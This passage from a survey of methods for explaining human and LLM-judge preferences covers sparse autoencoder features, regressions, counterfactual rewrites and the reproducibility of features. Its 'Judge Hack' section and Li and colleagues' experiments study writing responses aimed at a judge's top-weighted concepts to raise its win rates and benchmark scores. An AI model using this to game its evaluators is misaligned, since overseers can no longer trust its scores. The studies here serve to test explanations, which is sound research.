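So far, the procedure has produced a list of named differences without using any labels. Movva and colleagues call these the dataset's measurable preferences, meaning properties on which the paired responses differ, so that the labels could reveal a preference. An expressed preference is a property that does predict which response the rater chose.

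The distinction follows from how people make a preference dataset. The probability of a record is the product of three terms:

P(prompt) × P(responses given the prompt) × P(choice given the prompt and responses).

Measurable preferences depend on the first two terms, and expressed preferences depend on the third. If every pair in a dataset contains two secular responses or two religious ones, the coded difference d is always zero. The weight w enters the regression only as w·d, so every value of w fits the labels equally well.

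Rare differences cause a milder version of the problem. If a property differs in 1 per cent of 5,000 pairs, only 50 choices provide evidence about it. Even if raters are indifferent to the property, the response with more of it could easily win from 36 to 64 per cent of those pairs by chance.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens with ordinary chatbot responses. In one of its examples, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one, but if the model writes only secular answers, no label can record the disagreement. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to represent different values. In every country, a substantial share leaned towards traditional values. But when the researchers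 sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average across 21 models. When they asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent.

They then tested how this affects training, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with chatbots, often about contested subjects. A GPT-4o judge labelled each pair of responses in favour of whichever leaned further towards a chosen value, such as tradition, so the labels contained that preference by design. Models trained on responses sampled in the usual way barely learned it, winning only about half of their comparisons with the original model under the same judge. This held even for PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models. With responses from a single model prompted for diverse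 values, the trained models won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The labelling rule was the same throughout, so the difference came from the responses.

Zhang and colleagues used this way of prompting to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries. Its raters, like PRISM's, were instructed to start conversations guided by their values. Movva and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the two datasets and nevertheless found different kinds of features. Many of PRISM's features are about whether and how a response engages with the question, such as by giving substantive information about abortion or declining to share an opinion. Three of its 23 named features are about the model calling itself an AI or an assistant. Community Alignment's features are mostly about content, such as luxury versus budget travel. One, about favouring traditional and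 cautious choices that respect authority, is active in 20 per cent of pairs and has no counterpart in PRISM's list.

Neither dataset can be used to measure every preference. None of Community Alignment's named features is about refusing a request, so the dataset is a poor choice for testing whether people dislike refusals. Some of its responses may still differ in this way, because 32 features mostly cover differences that are common or large, and a rare one may not get its own feature. The main practical advantage of this check is that developers can run it before paying for labels.

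### From a feature to an expressed preference

For each named feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression that also includes length:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·ℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The researchers rescale z and ℓ to each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight β is therefore the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature when the difference in word count stays the same.

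The weight works on the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose β is 0.4. One standard deviation more of the feature multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or 1.49. A response with an even chance has odds of 1, which become 1.49, and its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 1.49 / 2.49, or about 60 per cent. Starting from 80 per cent, the odds go from 4 to 5.97 and the chance to about 86 per cent. (Movva and colleagues write that e^β multiplies the "log-odds", but this is a slip. It multiplies the odds, and the log-odds go up by β.)

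A standard deviation is hard to picture for a feature that is zero in most pairs, which is one reason to report the win-rate effect as well. To calculate it, the researchers drop the pairs where the feature is zero and refit the regression using only the feature's sign. They then compare A's predicted chance of winning when A shows more of the feature with its chance when B shows more, at the same difference in length. If these chances are 60 and 40 per cent, the win-rate effect is +20 points. This is about twice the effect measured from a tie, because the comparison starts from the case where B shows more of the feature. Calderon and colleagues measure their lifts from a tie, so those lifts are not directly comparable with win-rate effects.

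Each regression includes only one feature besides length, so the same choices can be counted more than once when features overlap. The same is true of the traits that Findeis and colleagues measured separately. In PRISM, the three features about a response calling itself an AI or an assistant have win-rate effects of 5 to 8 points in the same direction, and these effects probably reflect a single dislike.

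### How well the features predict the choice

To see how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues predict the choices from all the features at once and compare the result with two stronger predictors. One is a logistic regression on the full embedding difference, before the sparse autoencoder compresses it. The other is a reward model with three billion parameters that reads the full prompt and response and was trained on the same dataset. One with eight billion parameters did about as well. The table gives the AUC of each, and its last column shows the features' gain over guessing as a share of the reward model's gain.

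| Dataset | Features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Share of gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67 |

The 67 per cent that Movva and colleagues report is the average of the five shares. (Dividing the average gains instead gives 65.) On Arena the features predict nearly as well as the reward model, but on HH-RLHF they recover less than a third of its gain, so we can be less confident that a list of criteria from HH-RLHF fully explains that dataset's labels.

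On average, AUC falls by 0.063 from the reward model to the full embedding difference (the middle column), and by another 0.031 from there to the features. About two thirds of the loss therefore occurs before the sparse autoencoder is applied. A better way of finding features in the same embeddings could recover some of the last third, but it could not recover the first two thirds as long as the prediction is a weighted sum.

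Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI. On each of five datasets, they took the top ten features from each method and counted how many were statistically significant predictors of which response was chosen, controlling for length and the other nine features. Their sparse autoencoder had 43 significant features out of 50, and Inverse Constitutional AI had 28. When they put both sets into one regression, the counts were 34 and 21. On the safety dataset PKU, however, the methods tied at 8 each when tested separately, and Inverse Constitutional AI led 8 to 4 in the joint regression.

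These counts measure whether features predict choices without repeating one another, not whether the features are useful. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broad principles, such as answering directly with specifics, and missed narrower ones, such as Arena voters' preference for headings and lists. Movva and colleagues suggest that the methods may complement each other. They had three outside machine-learning researchers rate 47 of the most predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 had clear names and 41 helped the researchers understand what people prefer.

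### Five ways to extract features

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same idea to LLM judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They combined pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM and removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, which left 27,734 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all from late 2025, then judged every pair. Since each judge is the same model on every dataset, the researchers could train one sparse autoencoder on all the pairs.

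Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of producing 32 features. Three start from the embedding difference, as Movva and colleagues do, and apply PCA, a sparse autoencoder with 32 features, or a larger one with 128. With the larger autoencoder, a regression that sets most weights to zero picks the 32 features that best predict the judge's choices. The other two methods are supervised, meaning that the judge's choices shape the features from the start. The researchers train a neural network to predict those choices, then apply either PCA or a sparse autoencoder to the layer of 32 numbers just before the network's final score.

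| Method | Features with a name that passed | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger sparse autoencoder, best 32 features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Where the second column gives a range, the number of named features varied by judge. A name had to pass a test much like the one Movva and colleagues use, but on 100 pairs in which the feature was strong. The AUCs use all 32 features, named or not, so even the plain sparse autoencoder's 0.61 to 0.66 is based partly on 14 features that nobody could describe reliably.

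Among the unsupervised methods, moving from PCA to the sparse autoencoder adds 14 named features and lowers AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02. The supervised methods predict far better. For GPT-5.1, they raise the gain over guessing from 0.13 to 0.31, which Wedgwood and colleagues report as a 138 per cent improvement. But at most six of the supervised methods' features have a name that passed.

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relation between embedding differences and the judges' choices is strongly nonlinear, so a weighted sum can't express it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the supervised network also receives the prompt's embedding and terms that combine prompt and response, which the other methods lack. Among the human labels that Movva and colleagues studied, such information added little to a weighted sum on average, though LLM judges may depend on it more. The supervised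 AUCs may also be too high. Wedgwood and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs when they trained the network and again when they tested the features, but they don't say whether it was the same fifth. If it wasn't, the network had been trained on the judge's choices for many of the test pairs.

### Why readable features predict less

A sparse autoencoder uses its features for whatever recurs in the responses, whether or not it affects the evaluator's choices. If half the pairs differ in how much they mention food, food is likely to get a feature. The supervised network avoids this waste because it is trained only to make the final score accurate, but that training doesn't push it to keep each property in a single feature.

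This makes features unreadable. Suppose a judge's choices depend on 1.2 × s + 0.5 × c, where s is again specificity and c is caution. The network could store s and c, or it could store s + c and s − c with weights of 0.85 and 0.35, and every pair would get the same score either way. The strongest examples of s + c would be pairs in which one response is both more specific and more cautious. A language model asked to name a single difference would have to choose either specificity or caution, and that name would be wrong for many of the test pairs.

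A sparse autoencoder applied to the network's 32 numbers yields only four to six named features, although it should help to separate such mixtures. The network has probably already merged many properties by that stage, since it only needs to keep how much the judge would like each response. A feature for overall appeal would predict choices very well, but its only accurate name would be something like "better", which explains nothing and which the naming instructions rule out as too vague.

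The readable features probably miss some information because the embeddings barely contain it. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from correctness that depends on the particular prompt. For example, a home exercise timetable might include one exercise that needs a barbell the user doesn't have. Its embedding would be almost the same as that of a timetable without the mistake, but a reward model takes the whole text as input and can learn to penalise a plan the user can't follow.

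A single weight also can't represent a preference that changes with the request. Raters might favour refusals of dangerous requests and dislike refusals of harmless ones. If both cases were equally common, the weight for refusing could be close to zero even though refusals decided many of the choices. This may be one reason the features do so badly on HH-RLHF, where raters judged both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some features partly avoid the problem because the response reveals what was requested. One example is a feature for engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing. Other weights depend heavily on which prompts are in the dataset. Raters on Community Alignment strongly reject responses that stress sustainability, but Movva and colleagues attribute this largely to prompts where sustainability was irrelevant.

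The remainder may also include patterns that predict the labels but were not anyone's reason for choosing. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that standard preference models treat every difference between two options as an equally plausible cause of the choice. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, a person would guess that small classes mattered and alphabetical order did not, but a model fitted only to the choices has no prior knowledge that favors one explanation over the other.

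Their remedy starts from reasons again but connects them to the embeddings. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each of two options, without seeing which one people chose, and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. It then compares options on each dimension. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches those comparisons. For chatbot responses, the 15 named dimensions covered about 6 per cent of the variation in embedding differences, only 14 per cent of what PCA covers with the same number of directions. For moral dilemmas, films and wines they covered 14 to 17 per cent.

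That 6 per cent figure probably makes the named reasons look weaker than they are. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated it over options drawn at random from the whole collection, so much of the variation may be in subject matter, which differs little between two responses to the same prompt. The figure also measures how much of the variation in the text the reasons explain, not how well they explain people's preferences. A dimension can account for very little of how responses vary and still determine which one a rater picks. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested predictions of people's choices only for moral dilemmas and films.

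## How can one tell whether a criterion drives the choice?

A weight shows that a concept predicts an evaluator's choices. The concept drives those choices only if changing it alone would change some of them. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features affect human preferences this way. Calderon and colleagues also say their method is not causal, but they expect a regression to give a useful approximation if it includes the relevant confounders, meaning other properties that accompany a concept and also affect the choice.

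### Four ways a weight can mislead

The simplest error occurs when the analyst's list omits a concept that affects the choice. Suppose an evaluator cares only about specificity, with a weight of 1.2, but the analyst has listed only headings. If the response with more headings is also more specific in 80 per cent of pairs, and less specific in the rest, the response with more headings will win 66 per cent of the time. The regression then gives headings a weight of about 0.67, even though adding headings would not change the evaluator's choice. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

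Adding specificity to the list solves the problem only if specificity and headings favour different responses often enough. Suppose they favour the same response in 980 of 1,000 pairs. The regression can use those pairs to estimate that the two weights add up to about 1.2, but it has only the other 20 to estimate how that total is divided. The more specific response should win about 15 of the 20, but it could easily win only 12 by chance. If it did, the regression would estimate weights of 0.8 for specificity and 0.4 for headings, giving headings a third of the total even though they have no effect.

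When an autoencoder supplies the concepts, the weight applies to a feature, and the feature's name may be inaccurate. Suppose a feature responds to chatty, informal writing. If its five strongest examples all contain emojis, a language model may name it "uses emojis", and the name may pass the fidelity test because emojis and informality often appear together. A developer who reads that raters dislike emojis may remove them from a chat model's responses and find that raters dislike the responses as much as before, because the writing is still informal.

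Language models also do most of the coding, which can make an explanation circular. Suppose a judge favours confident writing, and the model that codes "accuracy" tends to rate confident responses as more accurate. The regression will give accuracy a large weight for this judge, even if the judge never detects an error.

In two of the main regression studies, the model that did the coding was also one of the judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro coded the concepts for Calderon and colleagues, and their regression predicts its choices best. GPT-4-Turbo listed the errors for Li and colleagues. When it was the judge, a response with fewer severe errors had a 76 per cent chance of winning on average, other things being equal. The highest figure among the other 31 models was 65 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo may have been better at spotting errors, but the gap may also exist because it had listed those errors itself.

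Circular coding may be one reason why Calderon and colleagues could predict LLM judges' choices so much better than human labels. This is an inference, and removing the judges' inconsistent verdicts probably helped too. One result also limits how much circularity can explain, because the fitted model agreed with its evaluator more often than any two evaluators agreed with each other. If the codes had recorded only which response Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred, the model fitted to GPT-4o could have matched GPT-4o no more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro does.

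An analyst can reduce the risk by choosing a coder model from a different company, though language models trained on similar text may still behave similarly. A program can do the coding for surface patterns. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each candidate pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The count then doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but the method can't cover properties that can't be reduced to a line of code, such as tone or topic.

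### Do people agree with the explanation?

The weakest kind of test is whether people would describe the responses the same way a model does. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed such a test in a study by Calderon and colleagues, where its labels were usually at least as close to the majority view as a single student's were.

That result supports the codes but gives no evidence about the weights. It also doesn't rule out circular coding. The students often disagreed with one another, so a model could match them as well as they match each other and still code doubtful cases in favour of the response it prefers overall.

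A more demanding check compares the explanation with the reasons people give for their choices. Some raters for Community Alignment, the dataset of comparisons from five countries, wrote down why they preferred a response. Movva and colleagues did not use these reasons to train their autoencoder. For 5,000 pairs, they had a language model check whether the rater's reason matched any of the four features active in the pair. The reason matched in 60.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random. Every feature matched at least 32 reasons, and the most common one matched 866.

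The gap is large, but the comparison favours active features, because an active feature marks a difference between the two responses and raters usually explain a choice by pointing to a difference. The result therefore confirms that the features describe differences people notice. Testing the weights would require comparing active features with large weights to active features with small ones. The 33.3 per cent figure also suggests that the matching was generous or that many of the reasons were vague.

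Raters may also be wrong about their own reasons. Movva and colleagues point to older psychological research showing that people struggle to describe their reasoning accurately. A rater who chose a response for its layout might sincerely write that it was more informative. Whether a rater's stated reason matches a feature is therefore weak evidence of whether that feature affected the choice.

### Writing responses to suit the judge

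A stronger test uses the explanation to change the responses. If a judge rewards the concepts with the largest weights, responses written to show more of them should win more often. Calderon and colleagues call this test Judge Hack. They had two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, write a plain response to each of 400 new prompts, 50 from each domain. The models then answered again, this time instructed to consider the four concepts with the largest weights for a given judge in that domain. As a control, they also wrote responses guided by four random concepts. The judge compared each guided response with the plain one. The win rates below count a tie as half a win, so 50 per cent means no advantage.

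| Judge | Writer | Win rate with top four concepts (%) | Win rate with random concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.4 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4 | 45.8 |
| QRM, a reward model | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1 | 44.1 |
| QRM, a reward model | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1 | 36.0 |

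In every row the top concepts beat the random ones by 10 to 21 points, so the weights carry information about what each evaluator rewards. The win rate against plain responses is harder to interpret because random concepts also raise it. They account for 15 of the 36 points by which Gemini 1.5 Pro's 85.9 per cent exceeds an even chance. Perhaps any list of qualities to consider makes GPT-4o-mini write a longer or more careful response.

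With QRM, the plain comparison would wrongly suggest that the explanation had failed. Responses that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote to follow QRM's top concepts won only 50.1 per cent of the time, but those it wrote to follow random concepts won 36.0 per cent. The instruction to follow concepts seems to have lowered the responses' QRM scores, and the top concepts made up for the loss.

Judge Hack does not isolate a single criterion. A writer told to consider "depth of knowledge" and three other qualities will change many things at once, probably including length, and any of these changes might explain the judge's preference. Some concepts are also too broad to be informative. "Helpfulness" ranks high for the LLM judges, but asking for a helpful response is close to asking for a better one.

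A companion test, Tie Break, uses human preferences to correct a judge on ties, the pairs where its verdict changed when the responses swapped places. Calderon and colleagues asked the judge which response better fits four given concepts, instead of asking again which is better. When Gemini 1.5 Flash resolved its own ties this way, agreement with the human labels rose by 1.8 points with random concepts, 2.2 with the judge's own top four, and 2.9 with people's top four. It rose by 5.2 points with the four concepts whose human weight most exceeded the judge's. Concepts chosen by this difference gave the largest gain in nine of the ten combinations of two judges and five sets of ties.

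The gains are small in absolute terms. An unresolved tie counts as half a correct answer, so a gain of 5.2 points raises agreement on the tied pairs from 50 to about 55 per cent. Those pairs are about a fifth of the data, so the overall gain is roughly one point. Tie Break also can't show whether a criterion influenced the human raters or only correlates with their choices. If people favoured responses with headings only because those responses tend to be more specific, telling the judge to look for headings would still raise its agreement with the human labels.

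Li and colleagues had earlier tried to shift benchmark scores in a similar way. They gave chat models a standing instruction to satisfy either the three properties that a judge favoured most for that kind of request or the three it favoured least. AlpacaEval 2.0 measured how often the judge preferred a model's responses to GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary responses, over 805 prompts. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the instruction to satisfy the top three properties raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 50 to 81.9 per cent, and the scores of three other models by 13 to 29 points. The instruction to satisfy the bottom three changed scores by about 3 points at most, so merely adding an instruction doesn't explain the gains.

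The result was much weaker with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The top three properties changed scores by between −0.6 and +2.8 points, while the bottom three lowered them by up to 28. Two of the researchers also judged responses to 80 of the prompts. In their judgments, the top three properties raised scores by at most 4 points, and the bottom three lowered them by 2.5 to 20. The losses are hard to attribute to particular weights. For example, admitting limits was among GPT-4-Turbo's least preferred properties for creative writing, but repeated admissions of limits may simply make a story worse.

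In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used the fitted regression instead of the judge to label a set of pairs, and dropped those where its prediction was close to even. They trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, on the remaining 4,000 or so labels. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the model's win rate rose from 6.5 to 17.3 per cent, and when they reversed the labels it fell to 4.1 per cent. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, it rose from 3.1 to 4.1 per cent. The benchmark's judging prompt differed from the one used to collect the judge's preferences, so the regression had captured something that carried over from one prompt to the other. But a regression can predict a judge's choices from criteria that don't drive them, as long as those criteria are correlated with the ones that do.

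### Changing one property and nothing else

To separate the effect of one criterion from the effects of others that occur with it, researchers make a counterfactual rewrite, a copy of a text with one property changed, and measure how the evaluator's output changes. Ravuru and Srivastava show how often this test overturns a conclusion drawn from a correlation. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten surface patterns, such as words shared between the sentences, predicted the answers in the training data. The researchers had GPT-4o edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the model's prediction changed.

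BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. In a separate test on film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 predictive word patterns that the researchers could test, though the test covered only one training run of one model.

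These models classify sentences, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not run the editing step on preference data. But the result shows that an evaluator could ignore a concept that strongly predicts its choices. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else in the text fixed. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate each pattern's contribution.

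Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address the problem of imperfect edits for reward models. They define the effect of a property as the average of

R(response with the property) − R(response without it),

where R is the reward model's score and the two responses are otherwise identical. A simple comparison of average scores doesn't estimate this. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the difference in scores will include the effect of the typos.

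GPT-4o, which rewrote each negative review as a positive one to isolate the effect of sentiment, also corrects typos without being asked. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore still mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos.

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice and leave the original out of the comparison. If a response has the property, GPT-4o first removes it and then puts it back. The estimated effect is

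R(second rewrite, property restored) − R(first rewrite, property removed).

If a response lacks the property, GPT-4o rewrites it to add the property, then rewrites that version to remove it. The property's effect is the first rewrite's score minus the second's. Because GPT-4o rewrote both texts, neither has typos, and the effect of correcting them cancels out.

The researchers tested the method on a property that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite of it started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, so a single rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the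 double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both fell further below zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the property. The second assumption would fail if a reward model penalised typos more heavily in a formal response than in a casual one. The first assumption may not fully hold for length, because a rewriter has to invent material to lengthen a response and drop material to shorten it. The estimate then probably measures the effect of the kind of material GPT-4o adds, which may be less valuable than what a careful writer would add.

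For several leading reward models of the time, double-rewrite estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than estimates from simple comparisons, while the estimates for sentiment were larger. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how researchers measured it. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. They estimate that the correction achieved less than it seemed to, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

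A rewrite also tests only the property that its instruction describes. "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" are different interventions, and researchers still have to read the rewrites to judge whether they changed what was intended. The method is cheap to use on reward models, which can score any number of texts. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Human raters would have to read and judge every new pair, so causal evidence about people is much more expensive to collect.

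### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

Rewriting responses can test a named property, but the list of properties a sparse autoencoder supplies may be unreliable. For example, a feature may miss many cases of the property it seems to represent. Movva and colleagues' fidelity test would not reveal this, because it uses only pairs where the feature is active.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such missed cases in autoencoders trained on the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it, had another language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose meaning seemed clear, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer.

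In a blind comparison, people rated 79 per cent of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it, so the texts themselves did not cause the failures.

A feature that misses cases it should detect would distort the regression weights fitted to preference data. If a feature for refusals missed half of all refusals, the regression would treat the responses in those pairs as if they did not differ in refusal, and it might attribute the effect to an overlapping feature. Average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew, so autoencoders with only 32 features may be less affected.

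Chance also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. For one with 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of the features recurred from run to run. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest values were less consistent than an older type, and Movva and colleagues use a version of the less consistent type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is one useful way to divide up the data, not a complete list of what a model uses.

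Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that features are more likely to recur when autoencoders are trained on more data. They compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million internal states. For the type that Movva and colleagues use, 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million states had a close match in the large run, compared with 29 per cent of those learned from 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the original states nearly as well, so good reconstruction is no evidence that the features would recur. In one loosely matched pair, a language model described the feature from the small run as medical words and its counterpart as mathematical expressions and code.

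Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less worrying account of these differences between runs. The features that recur carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually, but together they cover much the same part of the data in every run. Two runs may therefore support the same predictions even though an analyst would read different criteria from them. For example, one run might have separate features for specificity and caution, while the other has features for their sum and difference.

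These percentages come from autoencoders trained on language models' internal states, usually with thousands of features, so they do not apply directly to 32 features that describe differences between responses. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever a claim depends on individual features. For preference data, this check should take little compute. An analyst can train ten small autoencoders from different random starting points and report only the criteria that appear in most of them.

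## What do human raters reward?

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven preference datasets. People chose the winning responses in six, while a language model supplied most of the labels in the seventh, a training mixture called Tulu 3. The reported effects on win rate are adjusted for length, but they are correlations.

The table shows the largest effect in each direction for the six human datasets, in percentage points.

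| Dataset | Who chose | Most rewarded | Most penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors to a public website | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Hired raters in five countries | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | 115 raters | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
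| PRISM | 1,500 participants | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Forum users, by upvoting | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU | Annotators for a safety dataset | Long, reflective essay (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |

Raters reward direct, on-topic answers in almost every dataset. Structured formatting is the only other property that predicts choices consistently across datasets. HH-RLHF raters favour direct advice over clarifying questions by only 7 points, but they penalise responses that express uncertainty or deflect by 14. In Tulu 3, a direct and substantive answer has a 41-point advantage.

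These effect sizes are hard to compare because the rival responses differ. In PRISM, an informative answer is compared with a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, while in Community Alignment, practical suggestions are often compared with a full answer that turns the question into an ethical or social critique. PRISM's effects are also probably inflated, because its raters ranked four responses at a time and the researchers used only the best and worst of each set.

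Most other preferences appear in only one dataset. PRISM encouraged its participants to raise contentious subjects, and many of their preferences concern how a model handles them. Participants reward substantive information about abortion (+11) and neutral discussion of religion (+9). They penalise definitive opinions (−8), but less than refusals to express any opinion (−14).

### Preferences that change sign

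Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so its features have no exact counterparts in the other datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve general properties and had GPT-5-mini mark which response showed more of each, in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it and reacted to it more strongly than to any other property. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while Community Alignment raters disliked them. Movva and colleagues chose the properties partly because they looked interesting, so conflicts may be less common among preferences in general.

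Raters disagree more sharply about refusals. Arena voters penalise refusals by 31 points. In the strongest examples, one response refuses a toxic request and the other fulfils it, and voters almost always choose the one that fulfils it. HH-RLHF raters instead penalise compliance with violent or illegal requests by 14 points, and PKU raters penalise compliance with harmful requests by 34 points.

Some of this conflict may come from differences between the requests. The Arena examples that Movva and colleagues print are all requests for fiction, some of it sexual and some grotesque, whereas the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. The same person could want a chatbot to write a grotesque story and to refuse to help with a burglary.

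The Arena feature also seems broader than its name. It is active in 16 per cent of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8 per cent. Separately, responses lose 14 points for avoiding sexual descriptions. This penalty did not change when the researchers removed the pairs with explicit refusals, so a dislike of refusals alone can't explain it. However, a third feature, for producing explicit content instead of refusing, has an effect of only +1, which is hard to reconcile with the other two.

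Experimental evidence also suggests that people dislike refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared satisfaction with genuine answers, hallucinations (answers the model made up) and refusals. People were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even then, people who saw refusals were slightly less satisfied on average across all responses than people who saw none.

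Developers often train on several datasets together, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. A reward model trained on both Arena and HH-RLHF could learn each dataset's preferences if the prompts showed which ones applied. Otherwise it would learn a compromise that neither group of raters expressed.

### Who chose, and between which responses

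The datasets differ in their raters, instructions, prompts and responses, so comparing them can't show which of these caused a conflict. The instructions probably matter for refusals. An Arena voter has typed the request and presumably wants it fulfilled, while HH-RLHF's raters were judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

The raters were also recruited in different ways. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) criticise Arena for relying on anonymous, self-selected visitors who often vote after very little interaction. They work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in this criticism. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, trained them, and checked their work with attention tests and human audits. More careful raters may give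 more consistent labels, but those labels are not necessarily closer to what the public wants.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, so comparing them shows most clearly how the responses affect the results. PRISM's responses differ mainly in style and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ mainly in content. In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 named features are statistically significant predictors of raters' choices, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM. This may be because Community Alignment's responses differ in more ways, rather than because its raters have more criteria.

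### A criterion is not yet a reason

Community Alignment's raters penalise responses that emphasise sustainability by 34 points, probably because those responses do not address what the user asked. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the chosen response recommended a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one put sustainability first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. When a beginner wanted to build a website, the rejected response started with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75 per cent of the raters identify as centrist or left-leaning.

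Such pairs are likely because Zhang and colleagues had a model write three responses with diverse values to the opening prompt of each conversation, and added a fourth, ordinary one. A question unrelated to the environment could therefore get an environmental answer.

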